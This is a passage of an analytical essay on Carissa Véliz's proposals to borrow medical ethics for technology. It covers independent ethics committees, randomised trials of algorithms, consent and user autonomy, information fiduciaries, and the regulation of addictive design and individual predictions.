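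The researchers give a different account. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident, and he says OpenAI cited his communication with METR as the reason for firing him. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company was still developing its policies for such an investigation while they worked on it. They say that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also say that Wang accidentally opened an executive's email, using access that the company had granted for recruiting and failed to remove when asked, and reported it within minutes. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

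None of the three sat on an ethics committee or had the kind of guarantee Véliz proposes, so the case doesn't show whether such a guarantee would work. Without the details of the alleged violations, outsiders also can't tell whether the dismissals were justified.

The case shows where a guarantee could fail. No company would promise to keep an employee who leaked its secrets, so the guarantee would need an exception for misconduct. If management alone decides what counts as misconduct, it can use the exception to remove a troublesome member. Unclear rules on confidential information would especially expose committee members who talk to outside auditors. These members would need clear rules, which the three researchers also ask OpenAI to provide, and someone outside management to hear disputes. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that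 at the end of October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers, but a letter from politicians is a poor substitute for either of these safeguards.

A company can build some of this independence into a board's design. Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier treat an AI ethics board's legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources as choices that a company can make well or badly. The best-known example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Facebook funded it with an initial $130 million through a separate trust. The board's charter forbids the trustees to remove members over their decisions about content, and those decisions bind the company. This is close to what Véliz wants, but the board rules on individual posts, where losing does the company little harm, and it cannot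 stop a product launch.

Another way to make a committee independent is to set it up at the organization buying the technology. Alan Cossitt, a hospital chaplain who has also developed technology, suggests this for health care in The Hastings Center's *Why Health Care Organizations Need Technology Ethics Committees*. Cossitt doesn't mention Véliz, but he too uses the hospital ethics committee as a model. The committee would first ask whether the hospital should use a new app or algorithm at all. The company selling the product could not dismiss the members, and the hospital would not lose a sale by refusing. Such a committee wouldn't help with products that people download for themselves.

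### Testing algorithms like medicines

A committee can only judge a product on the evidence it has, and in 2021 Véliz extended the medical comparison to how companies should produce that evidence. In *Privacy and digital ethics after the pandemic*, she complained that companies and governments were using the public as "guinea pigs" for algorithms that had not gone through randomised controlled trials. Researchers in such trials randomly assign people to receive a treatment or not, so that any large difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the treatment. Véliz developed the idea in *We Should Test AI the Way the FDA Tests Medicines* (2021), where "FDA" is the US Food and Drug Administration.

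Her main reason is that a prediction can help cause what it predicts, a theme she returns to in her 2026 book *Prophecy*. If credit rating agencies forecast a crisis in a country, investors may flee and cause it. The same can happen to a person. Suppose most employers in a city use the same hiring algorithm, which rates 100 people as poor prospects. A year later, 90 of them are still out of work. The algorithm's maker could say it was right 90% of the time, even though the employers rejected these people because of their ratings.

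Véliz's trial would break this circle. With invented numbers again, it might go like this:

1. A company has 200 applicants and assigns 100 at random to an experimental group and 100 to a control group.
2. The algorithm rates everyone, and gives 50 people in each group a low rating.
3. In the experimental group the company follows the ratings and rejects all 50 people with low ones. It never finds out how well they would have worked.
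4. In the control group recruiters choose without seeing the ratings. They hire 40 people, 20 of whom have low ratings.
5. After a year, 16 of the 20 people with high ratings are doing well, and so are 15 of the 20 with low ratings.

The low ratings in this example were nearly worthless, and the company could not have learned this from the experimental group. If only five of the 20 people with low ratings had done well, the algorithm would have looked useful.

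The test is good, but the recruiters may have picked the best of the 50 people with low ratings, which would make the algorithm look worse than it is. Hiring some people at random would avoid this, but few companies would agree to it. The applicants would also be in an experiment that affected their careers, so a research ethics committee should review the trial itself.

Véliz expects too much of trials when she writes that they "could ensure that we don't use racist or sexist algorithms". A trial can show whether using an algorithm leads to better results, but not whether its predictions are right for an acceptable reason. If a company's managers hold women back, the women it hires will appear to do worse whether or not the algorithm was used to hire them, and an algorithm that scores women lower may pass the trial. Some failures can also be found without a trial. Véliz cites an algorithm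 used by Michigan's unemployment agency that falsely accused 34,000 people of fraud. Checking a sample of the accusations by hand would probably have exposed the errors.

An algorithm that passes its tests may also stop working later. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine one that helps diagnose cancer and has learned that patients who live near a toxic factory tend to have serious forms of the disease. If the factory closes, the algorithm may keep recommending surgery that these patients no longer need. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal this overtreatment. They also point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they take in new data, so a single approval, as for a new drug, would not be enough.

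Véliz suggests an agency similar to the FDA to ensure that algorithms are tested enough. *An FDA for Algorithms* describes such an agency, which would classify algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm, keep them off the market until trials had shown that they were safe and effective, and impose disclosure rules and limits on their use. The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA also analyses companies' data itself and sometimes challenges their conclusions. An agency for algorithms would need to do the same. Otherwise, companies could publish only their favourable trials, which Véliz complains that drug companies do.

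### General-purpose models

Véliz's method suits an algorithm that makes one kind of decision with a measurable result. A general-purpose model might write software, draft contracts and tutor children, so no single trial could show that it was safe. Researchers could run a trial of one use, such as screening job applicants, but the company might replace the model before they had results.

Trials are also poor at detecting rare disasters, particularly when the victims are outside the trial. The break-in at Hugging Face, another company, happened during OpenAI's own testing. A committee that reviewed only finished products would have been too late to prevent it. This is another reason to copy research ethics committees, which approve experiments before they start.

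Governments ask for much less than Véliz does. The EU's AI Act classes hiring algorithms as high-risk and provides for an assessment before they go on sale, but their makers can generally do it themselves. The Act also requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, which is too short for anything like the hiring trial. Even the FDA doesn't require a randomised trial for most medical devices that use AI, and clears them because they are similar enough to a device already on the market.

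## Respect for autonomy and loyalty to users

Véliz's third proposal is that technology companies should leave more decisions to their users, whereas ethics committees, trials and regulators protect people by deciding for them. She defines autonomy as the capacity to act in accordance with reason in a way that responds to one's own motives. On this definition, a person can lack autonomy without being forced to do anything, if someone else is steering what they want.

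### From obedience to choice

Under the American Medical Association's 1847 code of ethics, patients were to give physicians "prompt and implicit" obedience and not let their own "crude opinions" interfere. Under the current code, patients who are capable of making decisions may accept or refuse any treatment a physician recommends. Véliz counts this move away from paternalism (overriding people's choices for their own good) among the most important ethical changes in the history of medicine.

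Véliz argues that patients should have a right to refuse treatment because medical decisions involve values as well as facts. Suppose two people have the same cancer, and a painful treatment would give each of them about another year. One accepts it because they want to see a grandchild born, while the other declines because they prefer a shorter, more comfortable life. Neither is making a medical mistake, since an oncologist can tell them what the treatment is likely to do but has no special knowledge of which life is better for them.

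Véliz thinks the same is true of technology. An engineer may know that a map app gives better directions when it records everywhere a person goes, but not whether that person would accept worse directions for more privacy. People should therefore be able to refuse, and companies should offer them an alternative. "We should be offered options," Véliz wrote in her summary of the article.

Doctors abandoned paternalism for reasons beyond this argument. In *The Heart of the Matter*, Burton, Clayville and colleagues (2019) attribute the change to social movements that sought to empower individuals and to more consumerist medicine, in which physicians wanted protection from malpractice claims. Technology companies already treat people as consumers, but they have had much less to fear from users whose wishes they ignored.

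### Terms of service and captured attention

Véliz applies the medical standard of consent to terms of service, which companies often reserve the right to change without telling anyone. A patient who agrees to one operation has not agreed to another, and can withdraw consent even after the operation has begun. Someone who joined a photo-sharing app in 2020 may find years later that the company has given itself permission to train AI on their pictures. Véliz saw some progress in the GDPR, which pushed companies to accept that people may prefer a less efficient service that protects their privacy.

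She also objects to products designed to capture attention, drawing on *Stand Out of Our Light*, a 2018 book by former Google employee James Williams. Familiar examples are endless feeds and autoplaying videos. Véliz writes that people asked about their goals in life might mention spending more time with their family, but few would mention spending more time on Facebook. Constant distraction keeps people from what they want, and perhaps societies from becoming more just. Having users click "I agree" can't fix this, because the design weakens the capacity that makes their agreement meaningful.

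The Facebook example is weaker evidence than it seems. Few people would list watching television among their goals in life either, and an evening of it doesn't show that they have lost control. Stronger evidence would be that people tried to stop and failed, or that a company deliberately made stopping difficult. Burton and colleagues give the borderline case of Gmail's suggested replies. Nobody has to use them, but their convenience gives people less reason to write in their own voice. If that violates autonomy, then many useful products do too.

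Véliz does not mention advance directives, which medicine uses to deal with this problem. In an advance directive, a patient records their wishes for a time when they may be unable to make decisions. A phone could similarly let a user limit an app to half an hour a day, and make them wait until the next day to raise the limit. This would put the user's considered decision ahead of what they feel like doing at midnight, and the company would not have to decide how much use is too much.

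### From patient to user

Before Véliz's article appeared, Burton and colleagues tested the comparison between patients and users on a fictional heart patient called Joe. Joe has early dementia and an implanted defibrillator, a device that can restart his heart. A cardiologist tells him that restarting it would be very painful and would probably have to happen repeatedly. Joe asks the doctor to turn the device off at his next visit, but changes his mind once he is home.

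The cardiologist can talk to Joe again and try to find out what he understands. But most technology has no professional between the user and the device, and its designers want one product to suit as many people as possible. Burton and colleagues distinguish recognising that someone deserves autonomy from enabling them to exercise it. Technologists who ask how to secure Joe's heart data take his interests seriously but give him nothing to decide. Burton and colleagues would still adapt medical consent for technology, and they insist that somebody must be responsible for it.

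Refusing is also harder for users than for patients. A patient who declines an operation normally remains the doctor's patient and can ask for pain relief. Someone who declines a dominant social network's new terms may lose their photographs, their customers and their easiest way of reaching relatives. A right to refuse does little for users unless the company has to keep serving those who refuse. Véliz's demand for options therefore matters more than consent itself, though she doesn't say how many options a company must offer or who should pay for them.

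People often consent without knowing what they are agreeing to. According to *Toward equitable digital health*, users of digital health services rarely read the consent documents and feel they have to accept them to get care. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog call this "consent theater". Better information can change whether people consent. *For the record*, a review of tools that record and write up medical consultations, reports that 81.6% of patients consented after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% did after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved. Many doctors don't read the terms and conditions either. In one study, only 66% of general practitioners had read them.

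Longer explanations would not necessarily help, because people stop reading when they get too many of them. A 2021 commentary in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, which cites Véliz, raises this "consent fatigue" in a debate about AI that looks for signs of depression in social media posts. It then turns from the user's consent to the role of developers. This makes sense because, if most people will click "yes" whatever the notice contains, someone has to make the product acceptable before the notice appears.

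Consent can even make matters worse. Some participants in *Engaging Stigmatised Communities in Australia with Digital Health Systems* worried that consent would make keeping data safe seem like a personal responsibility. Understanding how an entire health system shares data takes a lot of work, and some of the people asked to do it are seriously ill.

### When one person's choice affects others

Companies might reduce these problems by writing better notices and offering real alternatives. In *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, Nyrup (2021), then at Cambridge, describes a problem that these changes would not reduce. He does not reject the general principles that digital ethics has borrowed from medicine, but he thinks they give little help when values conflict. He cites Véliz's article as an example of work that looks to medical ethics for guidance, but does not discuss her argument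 about autonomy.

Nyrup argues that informed consent works when one patient has to weigh one set of values. A cancer patient who declines treatment gives up some of their own time for their own comfort. But digital technology often sets one person's interests against another's. Suppose 10,000 customers let a supermarket see their medical records, and it discovers that certain changes in what people buy tend to come before a diagnosis of depression. It can now use shopping alone to make a fairly good guess about a customer who refused to share their records. The supermarket respected that customer's informed refusal, but the refusal did not protect them.

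Conversely, people who refuse to use a technology can deprive others of its benefits. For example, an app that warns people they have been near someone with Covid-19 does little good unless many people use it. Nyrup does not think a single objector should be able to deprive others in this way, but he also does not think the majority should always win, because some groups have good reasons for caution. During the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, gay activists initially resisted reporting infections by name because people identified as HIV-positive faced discrimination.

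To supplement the principles, Nyrup looks to public health ethics, a branch of medical ethics that deals with decisions institutions make for whole populations. The approach he recommends is "accountability for reasonableness", which the philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin developed for rationing health care. It sets four conditions for a fair decision procedure:

- **Publicity:** anyone can find out the reasons for a decision.
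- **Relevance:** the decision rests on reasons that fair-minded people, looking for terms they can all justify to each other, would accept as relevant.
- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can change it in response to new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement:** voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the other three conditions are met.

The procedure is meant to produce decisions that people can accept as legitimate even when they think they are wrong. Nyrup compares this to accepting a "not guilty" verdict after a fair trial while believing that the defendant did it. He adds that others have proposed further conditions, such as including everyone affected and making up for differences in power.

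Nyrup suggests that legislators could require private technology companies to set up bodies of this kind. These would suit Véliz's programme because they would tell her ethics committees how to weigh stakeholders' rival claims. But they would be harder to run in a company than in the setting Daniels and Sabin had in mind. A health authority that refuses to fund one drug can spend the money on other patients, whereas a company that refuses to launch a product may lose the income. A company would also resist publishing its reasons, which might reveal its plans to competitors, so someone outside it would have to meet the enforcement condition.

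### Products that informed adults want

Véliz wants companies to respect people's choices and committees to have the power to block products. She does not discuss what should happen when these conflict. A committee might block a product that well-informed adults would choose to use, and those users could reasonably ask how this differs from a doctor deciding what is best for a patient.

The passage Véliz quotes from the current American code of medical ethics gives patients a right to accept or refuse treatment that a physician recommends, but not a right to any treatment they ask for. A doctor who declines to prescribe an antibiotic for a cold does not violate the patient's autonomy, and by the same reasoning a company need not sell everything people want. But a patient can ask another doctor, whereas a block by one of the public committees that Véliz wants to oversee companies might remove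 a product from the whole market.

A committee can restrict what companies do without thinking that users are bad judges of their own interests. If it stops a company from selling health data to insurers without people's knowledge, it is protecting their choices. It can also defend blocking a product on the grounds that it harms people who never agreed to use it. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, want bioethics to disentangle autonomy from beneficence and justice in medical AI. The distinction is useful here because telling patients that a diagnostic tool works badly for some of them doesn't make it work better.

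Companion chatbots are a harder case. In Véliz and Green's *Prophecy* (2026), a podcast conversation about Véliz's book of the same name, her Oxford colleague Caroline Green asks about people who are happier discussing their mental health with an AI. Véliz admits that it is hard to argue with someone who feels better afterwards, but replies that a chatbot may please people by indulging their desires too much, which may be bad for them in the long run. She points to lawsuits over teenagers who killed themselves. She may be right about the danger, but banning chatbots for this reason would be paternalistic towards adults who know the risks and have no trouble stopping. For them, respect for autonomy would favour warnings and a way out. The case for a ban is much stronger with children, whom medicine does not generally expect to consent for themselves.

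### The duty of loyalty

If people can't read every notice, they need to be able to trust the companies that write them. Véliz takes her solution from the Yale law professor Jack Balkin, who proposed that the law treat companies holding people's data as "information fiduciaries". *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) quotes his definition, under which an information fiduciary "has taken on special duties with respect to the information they obtain" in a relationship. Doctors and lawyers are the models, because we have little choice but to tell them things about ourselves that could hurt us.

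Balkin had American law in mind when he explained, in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), that the idea helps to protect privacy without breaching the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech. A company might claim that passing on what it knows about a customer is speech. But the law already stops doctors from passing on what patients have told them, so Balkin could argue that similar limits on companies are nothing new.

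A duty of loyalty would apply regardless of what the user had agreed to. Patients take pills without studying pharmacology, partly because they expect doctors not to prescribe for personal gain. Véliz's version of the duty is demanding, since she wants a person's welfare to "take precedence over economic interests". For a social network, this could mean giving up a notification that brings in advertising money but keeps people awake.

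In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), law professors Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen object that a company can't easily be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Many large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If the notification is profitable, shareholders benefit from keeping it even though users would be better off without it. Khan and Pozen conclude that Balkin's model would solve few of the problems with online platforms, and only by weakening directors' duties to shareholders or the principles of fiduciary law.

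Balkin replies that directors' duty to shareholders is to pursue profit within the law. If a statute required companies to be loyal to their users, directors would have to obey it, just as they obey environmental law even when polluting would be cheaper. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) also sides with him against Khan and Pozen. The reply seems right, but a company that merely promised to put users first would still face pressure from its shareholders, so Véliz's duty, like her licences, depends on legislation.

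Khan and Pozen's other worry, that the model encourages complacency about companies' market power and about businesses built on surveillance, is harder to answer. A doctor can be loyal to a patient and still earn a living, but a company that makes its money by watching people and selling advertisers access to them may have to choose between loyalty and its business. A strict duty of loyalty would therefore abolish the business model, which legislators could do more directly, while a lenient one might leave it unchanged and make it sound more respectable.

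Legislators would also have to decide whether loyalty should mean obedience or a promise to act in people's best interests, a question raised in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022). An obedient company would show a user as many videos as they asked for, while a company acting in their best interests might stop showing them at midnight. This is the conflict between choice and protection again, and Véliz's wording leans towards protection, because she speaks of welfare.

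### What the law requires so far

American courts have not established a general duty of loyalty. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* notes that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law, and argues that the idea is more useful as a model for legislation. In 2022, Congress considered a federal privacy bill with a section on loyalty but did not pass it. India's 2023 data protection law calls organisations that decide how to use personal data "data fiduciaries", but their duties are mostly the familiar ones of consent, security and limits on use.

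Lawmakers have moved further on addictive design, mainly to protect children. In 2024, New York and California passed laws that restrict addictive feeds for minors unless a parent agrees. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of California's law while the technology industry challenged it. The European Union's Digital Services Act also covers adults. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the act through features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. These rules are narrower than Véliz's duty of loyalty, but officials can check for a feature such as autoplay much more easily than they can judge whether a company is loyal to its users.

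### Predicting what a person will do

In *Prophecy*, Véliz extends her concern with autonomy from what companies take from people to what they predict about them. In the conversation with Green, she calls prediction the main ethical problem with AI. She accepts predictions about populations, which public health and supply chains need. But she thinks nobody should use predictions about a person's future to decide whether to give them a job or a grant, and she objects even more strongly to such predictions in the justice system.

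One reason is that such predictions can fulfil themselves, which was also why she wanted trials of hiring algorithms. Her other argument is about fairness, and it would apply even to an algorithm that passed its trial. Véliz says that when an organisation refuses someone an opportunity because of a forecast, it judges them for something they have not done. Society also holds people responsible for how their lives turn out, which is inconsistent with treating their fate as settled from the start. If autonomy means choosing one's values and living by them, a person must be able to turn out differently from the people they resemble in a database.

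This goes well beyond what she asked for in 2019, when she mostly wanted to remedy disrespect by offering people more options. A consent form doesn't help a job applicant if every employer requires the same assessment. The rule would be hard to apply. Recruiters also make predictions when they read references, and a judge deciding on bail often has to consider whether the defendant will return for trial. Véliz points out that many employers may use much the same algorithm, which makes its mistakes worse than one recruiter's, but employers could reduce that danger by using different methods. It is also hard to separate predictions about populations from predictions about individuals, since an insurer can use a forecast about a group to charge each member more.

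Medicine suggests a narrower rule. A doctor who tells a patient their chances of surviving five years is predicting an individual's future, and withholding the figure from a patient who wants it would be a return to paternalism. The patient can use the forecast to decide how to live, or ignore it. By contrast, an employer acts on a forecast that the job applicant usually doesn't see. Véliz's concern with autonomy gives her good grounds to restrict forecasts that other people use to close off someone's options, but not those that help a person choose among them.
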